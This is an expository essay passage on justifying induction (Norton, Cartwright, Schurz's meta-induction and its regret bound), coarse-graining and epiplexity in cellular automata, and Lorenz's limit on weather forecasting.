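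*The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021) objects that local facts like the one about elements are generalisations too, so justifying them by induction still leads to a circle or an infinite regress. Norton replies that the supporting facts needn't become increasingly general as we trace them back, because each can draw on results from elsewhere in science. This answers Kelly's puzzle about how induction could ever begin. It is less clear that mutual support gives us a reason to trust the whole network.

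### Cartwright's dappled world

Norton's arch depends on results from one science supporting results in another. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts that the sciences fit together so neatly. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she argues that laws hold only where a stable arrangement of parts, shielded from outside disturbances, produces regular behaviour. The solar system is a rare natural example, because the planets are far apart and little else disturbs them. Most other examples are man-made, such as laboratory equipment. She thinks there may be no laws outside these arrangements.

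One of Cartwright's examples, which she takes from the philosopher Otto Neurath, is a banknote that the wind blows across a square in Vienna. Physicists can predict the path of a metal ball in a vacuum extremely well, but they have no usable model for the banknote. Most would say that the laws of motion still govern it and that the forces are too complicated to calculate. Cartwright replies that success with shielded objects like the ball is evidence only about objects in similar conditions.

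Some evidence counts against Cartwright. If we let air into the vacuum a little at a time, the ball's fall changes gradually, as the laws of air resistance predict. This suggests that the laws also hold outside the laboratory. But for a bounded learner, it makes little difference whether the banknote obeys no law or a law that nobody can apply. She is also right that people often create the order they rely on, as the farmer does by digging a well.

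However, shielding works only if most outside influences are weak or easy to block. Cartwright's view therefore requires something like Russell's separable causal lines or Simon's weak links, at least where people manage to predict things.

### Weighting methods by their past success

Gerhard Schurz has tried to avoid making any assumptions about the world. His proposal, called meta-induction, applies induction to methods of prediction. Suppose a learner can see the forecasts of ten methods and how well each one has done so far. Some methods might be statistical and others astrological. The learner combines their forecasts, giving more weight to the methods with better records.

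A learner that copies the method with the best record can do very badly. Suppose one method always predicts 1, another always predicts 0, and the learner copies the first whenever they are tied. If the bits are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the learner first predicts 1 and is wrong. The second method is now ahead, so the learner predicts 0 and is wrong again. The methods are then tied again and the cycle repeats, so the learner is always wrong even though each method is right half the time.

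Schurz's learner instead predicts a weighted average of all the forecasts. Each forecast earns a loss between 0 and 1, such as the distance between the forecast and the outcome. A method whose losses add up to *L* gets a weight proportional to *e*^(−η*L*), where η determines how quickly the learner reacts to mistakes. With *m* methods and *n* rounds, a suitable choice of η guarantees that

learner's average loss − best method's average loss ≤ √(ln *m* / 2*n*)

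The proof comes from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice, which also studies the sleeping experts of the previous section.

1. Every method starts with a weight of 1. If the best method's losses add up to *L*\*, its final weight is *e*^(−η*L*\*), so the final weights of all the methods add up to at least this much.
2. Suppose the learner loses ℓ in some round. The loss must be convex, which means that a weighted average of forecasts never does worse than the weighted average of their losses. The methods' average loss in that round is therefore at least ℓ.
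3. It follows from a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, that the round multiplies the total weight by at most *e*^(−ηℓ + η²/8).
4. If the learner's losses add up to *L*, the final total is at most *m* × *e*^(−η*L* + *n*η²/8). Comparing this with step 1 and taking logarithms gives *L* − *L*\* ≤ (ln *m*)/η + *n*η/8.
5. The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln *m* / *n*), where it equals √(*n* ln *m* / 2). Dividing by *n* gives the bound.

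With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136 and the learner's total loss exceeds the best method's by at most about 34, or 0.034 per round. This version requires the learner to know the number of rounds in advance. For a learner that adjusts η as it goes, Schurz bounds the excess average loss by 1.77 × √(ln *m* / *n*), or about 0.085 here, which also shrinks to zero as the rounds continue.

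The proof doesn't depend on where the outcomes come from. An enemy who knew exactly how the learner worked could choose them, and the bound would still hold.

### Optimal among the available methods

The theorem guarantees that the learner does nearly as well as the best available method, but that method may be useless. If the outcomes are single pseudorandom bits, every feasible method has an average loss of about one half, and so does the learner.

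A learner can also fail in a very orderly world. In the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, a learner with only the two constant methods has an average loss of about one half. Adding a simple inductive rule, which predicts whichever bit has been more common and chooses 1 in a tie, would not help. *The Impact of Meta-Induction* shows that this rule is wrong every time, so its opposite, counter-induction, is right every time. A learner with counter-induction in its pool would soon rely on it, but meta-induction can only use the methods it is given.

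An unlimited learner could include all of the roughly 10³⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of programs, so about 301,000 rounds would be enough to bring the excess down to 0.034. A bounded learner could collect that much data but couldn't run that many programs, so it has to choose a small pool of methods. It does well only if the world suits one of them.

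Schurz's result is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem, even though the theorem implies that meta-induction does no better than any other method when all sequences of bits have equal weight. Equal weighting makes the bits behave like fair coin tosses, so if the loss is the distance between forecast and outcome, any forecast between 0 and 1 has an expected loss of one half. The sequences on which some method in the pool does better than this in the long run have a total weight of zero, so meta-induction's success on them doesn't affect the average.

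Schurz concludes that meta-induction, unlike the no-free-lunch theorem, doesn't rely on any particular weighting. In a 2023 reply, Wolpert pointed out that his theorems don't only concern equal weighting. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms, as many distributions of problems favour the first as favour the second. He regards meta-induction as one of many known results about how the errors of different algorithms are correlated. He also criticised Schurz for favouring a weighting like Laplace's, on which all proportions are equally likely. For the air in a bottle, this would imply an even chance that one half or the other contains more than three quarters of the molecules, which physics contradicts.

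Wolpert's last point doesn't affect the bound, which holds for every sequence and so needs no weighting. But he is right that the bound gives no reason to expect small errors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's analysis of the no-free-lunch theorems helps to explain why the bound can still be valuable. They distinguish algorithms that take only data as input from algorithms that also take a model, meaning a set of hypotheses that the user supplies. We can justify an algorithm of the second kind relative to its model by proving that it will do about as well as the model allows. Meta-induction is an algorithm of this kind if we treat the pool of methods as the model. The user still needs a reason to think that the model suits the problem.

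Schurz needs a second step to get from meta-induction to ordinary induction. He argues that inductive methods have done better so far than their rivals, such as clairvoyance, so a meta-inductivist should now rely on them. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (2024), he extends the argument from predictions to general claims. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, finds the second step unconvincing. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, is more sympathetic, but thinks the argument can justify only sticking with induction for now. This restriction seems right, because the bound limits the learner's total excess loss and doesn't imply that the method with the best record will do best in the next round.

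### Is the evidence for regularity circular?

The other views also face Hume's objection. Physicists have measured critical exponents in some fluids and magnets, and they expect others to behave similarly. Simon thought most things in nature were weakly connected because the systems he knew about were. Using such evidence to defend induction is circular, because it will persuade only people who already trust induction. Mathematical theorems don't remove the difficulty, because they only describe what happens if the world has the structure they assume.

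Richard Braithwaite and Max Black thought that this kind of circle could be harmless. The argument that induction will go on working because it has usually worked is "rule-circular", meaning that its conclusion isn't one of its premises but it uses the rule whose reliability it supports. Wesley Salmon replied that someone could defend counter-induction in the same way, by arguing that it has usually failed and so, by its own rule, will succeed next time. Salmon also imagined a crystal gazer who looks into his crystal ball to check whether crystal gazing works.

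If induction had usually failed, applying it to its own record would have led us to expect more failure, so it has passed a test it could have failed. Counter-induction, by contrast, supports its own use only when its record is bad. But this difference will impress only someone who already thinks a good record is a reason for trust. A rule-circular argument can therefore show that induction is consistent with its own record and reassure people who already rely on it, but it can't give anyone else a reason to start relying on it.

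Externalists hold that a method can justify beliefs simply by being reliable. They say that if the world is regular, the inductive argument for induction is good, whether or not anyone can prove that it is regular. *The Impact of Meta-Induction* replies that they must say the same about counter-induction in a world where counter-induction is reliable. Externalism may be correct about what knowledge is, but it doesn't help learners find out which kind of world they are in.

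A second reply appeals to coherence. Norton says that the parts of science support one another, which makes errors easier to find. Someone who denies evolution, for example, eventually has to question much of geology and the radioactive dating of rocks. Norton admits that other networks of mutually supporting beliefs are possible, including that of a conspiracy theorist who treats the lack of evidence for a plot as proof of a cover-up. He thinks such networks usually do worse than ordinary science when applied to the same subjects.

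But we could not rule out some rivals in time to help us. If we carefully rewrote every general claim in science in the style of "grue", with a change at some future time *t*, the new claims would support one another just as the old ones did. Norton can reply that only facts license inductions, so at least one of the two networks contains bad inductions. He also insists that his theory is about which claims support which, not about how people come to know things. This position is consistent, but it means a learner can't use coherence to decide between the networks before *t*.

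Some Bayesians have relied on coherence among degrees of belief. *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem* (de Canson 2025) discusses the classic defence of this approach by Colin Howson, who in 2000 described the problem of induction as the problem of saying what makes an inductive inference sound. But the rules of probability alone don't favour regular worlds. Suppose we gave our observations of green emeralds a probability of one half before we made them. Making them then doubles the probability that all emeralds are green, but it also doubles the probability that all are grue. Howson later accepted that Bayesian confirmation isn't inductive by itself.

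A third reply, pragmatic vindication, defends induction without proving that it will succeed. Hans Reichenbach argued that induction will work if any method will. Suppose we estimate the proportion of 1s in an endless sequence by the proportion so far. If the proportion settles towards some value, our estimates will eventually get as close to that value as we like. If it never settles, there is no value for any method to find.

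This argument is valid but weak. A rule that answers "nine tenths" for the first trillion bits and only then switches to the observed proportion has the same guarantee. Some sequences, such as the doubling blocks of the previous section, are predictable even though the proportion never settles. Schurz's version handles such cases if the better method is in the pool, and it gives a definite bound after a finite number of rounds. Norton says that Reichenbach's argument leaves us like a drowning man clutching at straws, though he considers it the best existing solution apart from his own.

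This is too harsh on Schurz's version, because a learner can include doing nothing among its methods. Suppose it can bet up to $1 at even odds in each of 1,000 rounds, and its pool contains nine ways of betting plus never betting. Winnings and losses cover a range of $2 a round, so the bound on its total shortfall behind the best method doubles from 34 to about $68. Never betting loses nothing, so the learner will lose at most about $68 whatever the world is like. If one of the nine methods bets $1 every time and is right 60% of the time, that method will win $200 and the learner will win at least about $132. This is a good reason to try induction when no single loss is ruinous, even for someone who has no idea whether the world is regular.

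## Do simple rules produce simple large-scale behaviour? Evidence from cellular automata

Physicists may find simple large-scale patterns only because they choose systems that have them. Researchers can avoid this problem with the simplest kind of cellular automaton, which has only 256 possible laws, by testing them all. They also know each law exactly and can write it down in only eight bits.

### Elementary cellular automata

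An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible arrangements, and a rule gives a new value for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who studied them in the 1980s, numbered the rules by reading the eight new values as a binary number.

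| Old values | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes. In class 1, the row settles into a steady state. Under rule 128, for example, any run of 1s shrinks from both ends until it disappears. Class 2 rules produce repeating or nested patterns. Class 3 rules, such as 30 and 146, produce patterns that look random. Class 4 rules, such as 110, produce small structures that move across a regular background and collide with each other. The boundaries between the classes are partly a matter of judgement.

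### Computational irreducibility

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with less calculation than it takes to run the process step by step. Some automata do have shortcuts. Rule 90 makes a cell 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. Two steps have the same effect as one step that compares the cells two places to the left and right, four steps have the same effect as comparing the cells four places away, and so on for each power of two. To find a cell's value after a million steps, we only need to check whether an odd number of 128 particular starting cells were 1. Simulating every step would require updating about 10¹² cells.

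Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most rules in classes 3 and 4 have no such shortcut. A random-looking pattern doesn't prove this, since rule 90 can also produce one and does have a shortcut. Rule 110 is the best-established case, because it can imitate any computer given a suitable starting row, so no algorithm can answer every question about its long-run behaviour, such as whether a given starting row will ever produce a given pattern.

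Wolfram also argued that irreducible processes are common in nature, and that this is why scientists find complex systems so hard to model. If so, it might seem that physicists should run simulations instead of looking for equations they can solve, but simulation would be little help to a bounded learner, which can't simulate a world much bigger than itself.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), object that this argument assumes people need exact predictions. People usually want to predict only large-scale features, which might follow a simpler rule. To test this, Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary rules.

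### The test for a coarse-graining

They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and replaced each block with a single coarse value. They then looked for a new rule *G* that predicts the coarse values. If *F* is the original rule, φ is the coarse-graining and *x* is the starting row, the condition is

φ(*F*^*N*(*x*)) = *G*(φ(*x*))

This is the earlier condition for prediction at the coarse level, with one step of the new rule matching *N* steps of the old one. The condition has to hold for every possible starting row. In *N* steps, a cell can influence only cells up to *N* places away, so a block's state after *N* steps depends only on itself and the two blocks beside it. The new rule therefore has the same form as the old one.

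The search works like this.

1. For every combination of three neighbouring blocks, run the old rule for *N* steps and record what the middle block becomes.
2. Choose a coarse value for each possible block.
3. Check every pair of combinations that have the same coarse values. If their middle blocks always end up with the same coarse value too, the coarse-graining works, and these results define *G*.
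4. If the check fails, try another choice of coarse values or another block size.

With two coarse values, there are 254 ways to assign a value to each possible block of three cells, excluding the two that give every block the same value. There are 65,534 ways for blocks of four and more than four billion for blocks of five.

### From rule 146 to rule 128

One of their examples turns rule 146, which looks random, into a very simple rule. It groups the cells into blocks of three and gives each block the coarse value 1 if it is 111 and 0 otherwise. We can check by hand that this works.

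1. Under rule 146, a cell becomes 1 only if it and its neighbours were 111, 100 or 001.
2. Suppose three neighbouring cells have all just become 1. Five old cells, *a* to *e*, determined their values, so *abc*, *bcd* and *cde* must each have been 111, 100 or 001.
3. If *abc* was 001, then *bcd* began with 01, which none of the three allowed patterns does. If *abc* was 100, then *bcd* must have been 001, and *cde* began with 01, which is again impossible. So *abc* was 111, and it follows that all five cells were 1s.
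4. A run of three 1s therefore always comes from a run of five, which comes from a run of seven, which comes from a run of nine. In the other direction, nine 1s always shrink to three after three steps.
5. So after three steps the middle block is 111 exactly when all three blocks were 111 at the start. In terms of coarse values, this is rule 128.

The coarse-graining discards details that still affect individual cells. If we replace one block with coarse value 0 with another, the change can spread through the detailed pattern without limit, but the coarse pattern stays the same.

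Some other coarse-grainings discard only details whose effects soon die out. With blocks of six cells, for instance, rule 146 has a coarse-graining that merges only two pairs of the 64 possible blocks. This loses hardly any information, but the new rule has 62 coarse values and a table with 62³ = 238,328 entries, compared with eight for the original. It also remains as complex as rule 146. To get a simple rule from a complex one, we have to discard details whose effects would have lasted.

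### What the 240 successes mean

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four classes. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the variants made by swapping left and right, 0 and 1, or both. In the transitions they mapped between elementary rules, coarse-graining never turned a simple rule into a complex one.

This may sound like strong evidence that simple rules produce simple large-scale behaviour. In their book chapter *Prediction*, Sornette and Osorio (2010) take it to show that even rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable" from the right perspective. They compare rule 110 with the air in an office, where the molecules move chaotically but the pressure follows the gas law.

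But the reduction of rule 110 to a simpler elementary rule predicts almost nothing. No row produces the pattern 01010 under rule 110, so that pattern can only appear in the starting row. If we use blocks of five and give 01010 the coarse value 1 and every other block the value 0, then all the coarse values are 0 after one coarse step, which is rule 0. Someone who knows this coarse rule can predict that 01010 won't appear, but learns nothing from it about the moving structures that make rule 110 interesting. The gas law, by contrast, predicts how the pressure will change when someone heats the room.

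The same trick explains most of the 240 successes, although Israeli and Goldenfeld don't put it this way. Under 226 of the 256 rules, some pattern has no predecessor. Such a pattern can't appear after the first row, so a large enough block always gives a reduction to rule 0. Under the other 30, every pattern has a predecessor. Fourteen of these depend only on whether the number of 1s among particular cells is odd or even, as rule 90 does, and they all reduce to rules of the same kind. The remaining 16 are the ones Israeli and Goldenfeld couldn't coarse-grain. So the total would still be 240 if the only coarse-graining of the 226 rules were the trivial one to rule 0.

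The trick fails for rule 30. A cell's new value is the opposite of its left neighbour's old value if the cell or its right neighbour was 1, and the same otherwise. We can construct a predecessor for any pattern by choosing the predecessor's two rightmost cells freely and working leftwards, because exactly one value of each further cell gives the right result. Every pattern can therefore occur after any number of steps, so rule 30 can't reduce to rule 0 at any block size.

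Some of the other reductions do make useful predictions. The one from rule 146 to rule 128 correctly predicts that 300 consecutive 1s will shrink by two cells at each step and disappear after about 150 steps. But it leaves out most of what happens. In a random starting row, one block in eight is 111. That falls to one in 512 after one coarse step and one in 32,768 after two, even though the detailed pattern stays as busy as ever.

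*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2005) gives better examples. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which a 1 is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. If we divide the road into blocks of two cells and record only the number of cars in each, the counts follow a rule of their own. A driver could use these counts to tell whether the road is empty, flowing or jammed.

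Another example is an automaton with 14 possible values per cell, which Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed in 1987 to imitate every other automaton. It is therefore as hard to predict in detail as rule 110. One coarse-graining reduces it to four values that never change, identifying three kinds of lasting structure of the sort Russell's postulate of quasi-permanence describes. However, Albert and Culik left parts of the rule unspecified. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled them in by letting a cell keep its value, which may have made lasting structures more likely.

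They also point out that we can build an irreducible world with a predictable part by giving each cell a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. A learner could predict the digits and ignore the letters. This works because the digits and letters never interact, so the example shows that such worlds are possible but doesn't show that they are common.

### A faster search

Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, looked for reductions with larger blocks. Israeli and Goldenfeld had checked every possible reduction of one elementary rule to another, but only for blocks of up to four cells. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to assign coarse values to blocks of seven cells, and checking them all at a thousand per second would take about 10²⁸ years.

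Song and Grochow's algorithm assigns coarse values to blocks one at a time. After each assignment, it checks the condition for every combination of blocks it can already evaluate. A single failure rules out a huge number of possibilities at once, and the algorithm goes back and changes an earlier choice. Often the choices so far determine another block's value, which the algorithm then fills in. It was fast enough to check all pairs of elementary rules on an ordinary laptop, for blocks of up to seven cells.

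The search found 56 new reductions. In 32 of them, the coarse rule makes every cell the same after one step. In another 12 the coarse values never change, in four they flip at every step, and in four they shift sideways. The last four reduce to rule 128 or the same rule with 0 and 1 swapped. All 56 appeared with blocks of five or six cells, and blocks of seven added none.

No reduction turned up for the original 16 rules, or for four others that Israeli and Goldenfeld had coarse-grained with a supercomputer, presumably using larger blocks. Song and Grochow leave open whether the 16 have any coarse-graining. They note that nobody has a general way to prove that no coarse-graining exists between two given rules at any block size, so a negative result for small blocks can't settle the question.

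### Are coarse descriptions almost certain at large scales?

Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that limited computing power caused the 16 failures. In their 2005 paper, they argue that nearly every automaton can be coarse-grained if the blocks are large enough.

Their argument is about the table that gives a block's new contents for every combination of three neighbouring blocks. For an elementary rule and blocks of *N* cells, the table has 2^(3*N*) entries of *N* bits each, which comes to 128 bits for blocks of two cells and about 10.7 billion for blocks of ten. But a short program can generate either table by running the original eight-bit rule on every combination. The larger the blocks, the more regular the table is compared with a random table of the same size, and this regularity could make coarse-grainings easier to find.

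Even small blocks provide some evidence for this. With blocks of two cells and two coarse values, about a third of the elementary rules have a coarse-graining, compared with about one in 16 million random tables of the same size.

Israeli and Goldenfeld couldn't prove that coarse-grainings become almost certain, so they ran two numerical experiments. One tested 10,000 random automata for each combination of block size and number of cell values, and counted how many had a block that could no longer appear after *N* steps. The share approached 100% as the blocks grew. We should expect this, because nearly all automata are irreversible. The result guarantees only the trivial reduction to rule 0.

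In the other, more interesting experiment, the researchers generated random rules whose tables had short descriptions, and looked for coarse-grainings that mapped half the cell values to 0 and the other half to 1. This excluded the trick of picking out a single impossible value. The success rate again approached 100% as the descriptions got shorter, and many of the successful rules behaved in complex ways.

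However, the researchers filled in each bit of these tables using a fixed function of a few preceding bits, rather than deriving the tables from real automata with larger and larger blocks. This method may create regularities that are unusually easy to use. They conclude that a system with a short rule doesn't contain enough information to be complex at large scales. This conclusion is too strong if complexity means difficulty of prediction, since a pseudorandom generator also has a short program.

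Even if a coarse-graining almost always exists, a learner has to find it. There are about 10³⁰⁸ ways to assign one of two coarse values to each possible block of ten cells. Israeli and Goldenfeld also knew the exact rule, while a learner inside such a world would have only observations, perhaps of a small part of the row.

### The cost of demanding exactness

Israeli and Goldenfeld require the condition for a coarse-graining to hold for every starting row, because cells have only a few possible values, which makes it hard to define a useful approximation. But most high-level regularities in science have exceptions. The gas law fails for the rare arrangements of molecules that would rush into one half of a bottle, so it would not pass a test like this one.

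Rule 30 has a regularity of this kind. The construction above shows that any pattern of *n* cells has exactly four predecessors of *n* + 2 cells, so if every starting row is equally likely, every pattern of *n* cells is equally likely at all later steps. At any given step, the number of 1s in a block of 10,000 cells will be between about 4,900 and 5,100 in 95% of cases. A learner could discover and use this regularity without knowing the rule. It doesn't count as a coarse-graining because some starting rows, such as a row of all 0s, are exceptions.

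The test counts even a summary that is always 0 after the first step, yet it excludes averages that are nearly always right. A better test would measure how much a learner with limited resources could find out.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues propose such a measure. Suppose that *X* is a random set of data, and consider all the programs that assign probabilities to its possible values and run within a time limit *T*. Let *P*\* be the program that minimises

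length(*P*) + E[log₂(1/*P*(*X*))]

where the average E is over the possible values of *X*. The formula adds the number of bits needed to write down the program to the average number needed to specify the data with its help. The length of *P*\* is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can extract. The other term, E[log₂(1/*P*\*(*X*))], is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

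For example, suppose that each item in a data set is a word chosen at random from a fixed list of 100 words, and that each word is a patternless string of 50 bits. If the data set has 10,000 items, the best program stores the list, which takes about 5,000 bits. Identifying each item then takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so the data take another 66,000 bits. The epiplexity is about 5,000 bits and the entropy about 66,000. A program without the list would need 500,000 bits for the data. If the data set had only 20 items, storing the list wouldn't be worthwhile, and the epiplexity would be close to zero.

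Coin flips have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as possible. For an observer limited to polynomial time, the same is true of a pseudorandom generator's output when the key is random. A constant sequence has little entropy and little epiplexity.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate these quantities by training neural networks. In their simpler method, the epiplexity is roughly the total amount by which the network's prediction errors during training exceed its final error. The network has learned a lot if its errors keep falling for a long time, and little if they never fall or fall almost at once. A more rigorous method usually gives an estimate several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank data in the same order.

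The definition limits a program's running time but not the time spent finding it. Levin's penalty for running time had the same weakness. The estimates partly correct for this by counting the computation used in training, but they can still miss structure that a different kind of learner would find.

### Three rules of the same length

Finzi and colleagues tested this on rules 15, 30 and 54. They trained networks to predict what a row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. The networks had one to nine layers and were 16 to 512 units wide. Before recording each starting row, they ran the rule for 1,000 steps so that any temporary patterns could die out. They estimated the two quantities for a dataset of 100 million tokens.

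| Rule | Exact reduction to an elementary rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Coarse values shift sideways | Low | Low |
| 30 | None known | High | Almost none |
| 54 | Rule 0 | Medium | High |

Rule 15 shifts the row by one cell and flips every value at each step. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, so the result is the original row moved 48 places. The networks learned this quickly. They made no progress on rule 30, and on rule 54 they kept improving slowly as they used more computation.

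All three rules have eight-bit tables, so the length of the underlying law doesn't explain the difference. Whether a rule has an exact reduction doesn't explain it well either. Rule 54's reduction to rule 0 is useless for prediction, but the networks still learned a lot about rule 54.

The result for rule 30 also depends on what the learner has to predict. In another experiment, networks predicted the row eight steps ahead as well as possible, but they did worse when they had to work out the earlier row from the later one.

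In a third experiment, the networks had to predict four steps of rule 30 on a row of 32 cells without seeing the first *h* cells, where *h* was at most five. They eventually reached the best possible score, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with *h*, which suggests that they were in effect testing all 2^*h* possible states of the hidden cells. Five hidden cells have only 32 possible states, but 100 would have about 10³⁰. A learner that sees only part of its world could therefore fail even if it knew the rule and only had to predict four steps.

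### A catalogue of moving patterns

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, is a cellular automaton on a flat grid. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead at the next step. A table of this rule has only 18 entries, one for each combination of a cell's state and its number of live neighbours.

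Many recognisable patterns appear on the grid. A two-by-two block stays the same forever, and a row of three live cells alternates between horizontal and vertical. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Some larger patterns, called guns, keep producing gliders.

Suppose two observers want to know where a glider will be after 4,000 steps. One uses a fast computer to simulate a grid of 2,000 by 2,000 cells, which takes 16 billion cell updates. The other recognises the glider and adds 1,000 to each of its coordinates. This is far quicker, but it works only if nothing gets in the glider's way, and it requires knowing what a glider looks like and how it moves. To predict more, the second observer also has to know about other patterns and what happens when they collide.

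Such a catalogue would soon be much longer than the 18-entry rule. Finzi and colleagues conclude that an observer with less computing power may need a longer description than one with more. The observer with more computing power needs only the rule and the time to apply it repeatedly. Larger grids contain more kinds of pattern, so the gap in length between the two descriptions should grow with the grid.

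They define this kind of emergence more precisely by comparing two observers with different time limits. The epiplexity is about the same for both over a single step, but over many steps it is higher for the observer with less time, and the difference grows without bound as the system gets larger. They haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition.

The evidence that some systems do comes from another experiment with rule 54, which compared a network that predicted the final row directly with one that could work through the steps in between. With little computation, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity rose as it used more computation. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step network suddenly became better and its epiplexity dropped sharply. The likely explanation is that it had learned the short rule and now had enough computation to apply it repeatedly,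 while the direct network had been learning facts about moving patterns and their collisions. This explanation fits the results, but it is inferred from the curves, not from the networks' inner workings.

Finzi and colleagues think such sudden drops are rare with real data, because simulating nature from its basic laws would take far too much computation. Over any realistic range, they expect learners with more computing power to find more structure.

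### Simple or learnable?

A bounded learner doesn't need its world to have a simple law at either the small or the large scale. Rule 30 has a simple law, but it doesn't help a learner predict a row 48 steps ahead. Rule 110 also has a simple larger-scale law, rule 0, but it leaves out everything a learner might want to know. In the Game of Life, the useful description is longer than the law, and it works because a learner can build it up one pattern at a time. A learner who knows only about blocks and gliders can make some good predictions.

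This weakens the idea that a learner should always look for the shortest description of its world. The shortest one may take too long to use, and a much longer one may give answers in time.

The catalogue is useful when patterns keep their shape and rarely collide. On a crowded grid, a glider hits something almost at once, so knowing its speed does little to predict where it will be. A random starting grid usually thins out until what remains is mostly small patterns separated by empty space. The catalogue therefore works much better at the end of a run than at the beginning, even though the rule stays the same.

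## Do small scales stay out of the way? The limits of weather prediction

Weather forecasters have to leave out most of what the air is doing. Global forecasting models typically divide the atmosphere into boxes 10 to 30 kilometres wide, so a whole thunderstorm can fit inside one, yet the forecasts are useful for more than a week. If the missing details were irrelevant the way most details of a magnet are, their effects would shrink at larger scales, and better measurements of large-scale weather would keep extending the forecasts. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that in the atmosphere these effects grow instead, and eventually ruin any forecast.

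### Ordinary chaos and the butterfly effect

Lorenz had already helped to found chaos theory with a 1963 paper about three simple equations. In ordinary chaos, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that errors double every day and a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches 1. A starting error of 1/8 then gives three useful days, 1/16 gives four, and 1/1,024 gives ten, so each halving of the starting error adds a day. Longer forecasts need much more precise measurements, but good enough measurements could extend the forecast to any date.

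Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* points out that the three equations don't describe how motions of different sizes affect one another. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) made a stronger claim about fluids in which motions of different sizes do interact. He proposed that some of these fluids obey exact laws but look to any observer just like fluids that don't. *Atmospheric predictability* (Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues, 2019) explains that he divided fluid systems into two classes. In one, we can make the error at any future time as small as we like by making the starting error small enough. In the other, the later error can't fall below a certain level unless the starting error is exactly zero, so forecasts have a fixed horizon.

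*The (real) butterfly effect* (Leung, 2020) traces the phrase "butterfly effect" to a 1972 talk about this stronger claim. Many people now use the phrase for ordinary chaos, but researchers who study the limits of forecasting often reserve it for the fixed horizon.

### Deriving the horizon

Air contains eddies of many sizes. An eddy's turnover time is roughly how long it takes to go round once. An error that has ruined the forecast for eddies of one size spreads to eddies twice as large in about one turnover time of the larger ones. How far ahead the weather can be forecast depends on the sum of these times.

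1. Let *E*(*k*) be the energy spectrum, which describes how the air's kinetic energy is spread over eddies of different sizes. The wavenumber *k* is proportional to one over the size.
2. The only way to combine *k* and *E*(*k*) into a quantity with units of time is 1/√(*k*³*E*(*k*)), so the turnover time should be proportional to this.
3. Lorenz assumed that *E*(*k*) is proportional to *k*^(−5/3). The turnover time is then proportional to size^(2/3), and eddies half as large turn over in 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, of the time.
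4. If the largest eddies have turnover time *T*, an error that starts among much smaller ones reaches them after about *T* × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …).
5. Even with infinitely many terms, this sum is only *T*/(1 − 0.63), or about 2.7*T*.

Suppose the largest eddies are 5,000 kilometres across and take five days to turn over. An error that starts in eddies about 5 kilometres across reaches the largest after ten steps, or 13.4 days. Measuring everything except eddies too small to see would extend the forecast to 13.5 days, a gain of about three hours.

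The result depends on the spectrum. If *E*(*k*) is proportional to *k*^(−3), then *k*³*E*(*k*) is the same for all eddies, and so is the turnover time. Every step takes *T*, so confining the error to eddies half as large always extends the forecast by another *T*, and there is no fixed horizon, as in ordinary chaos. With a steeper spectrum, small eddies turn over more slowly than large ones.

Leung and colleagues found that the borderline case is less clear than this argument implies. When they ran Lorenz's simplified model with a *k*^(−3) spectrum, each step took about 0.97 times as long as the next larger one. In a fuller simulation of two-dimensional flow, the ratio was about 0.85. The resulting horizons are long but finite, at about 29 and 6.5 times the longest step. The fuller simulation covered only about eight halvings of size, so its figure is an extrapolation, and they could not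 explain the disagreement with Lorenz. Like Lorenz, they concluded that there is no finite horizon when the spectrum is steeper than *k*^(−3).

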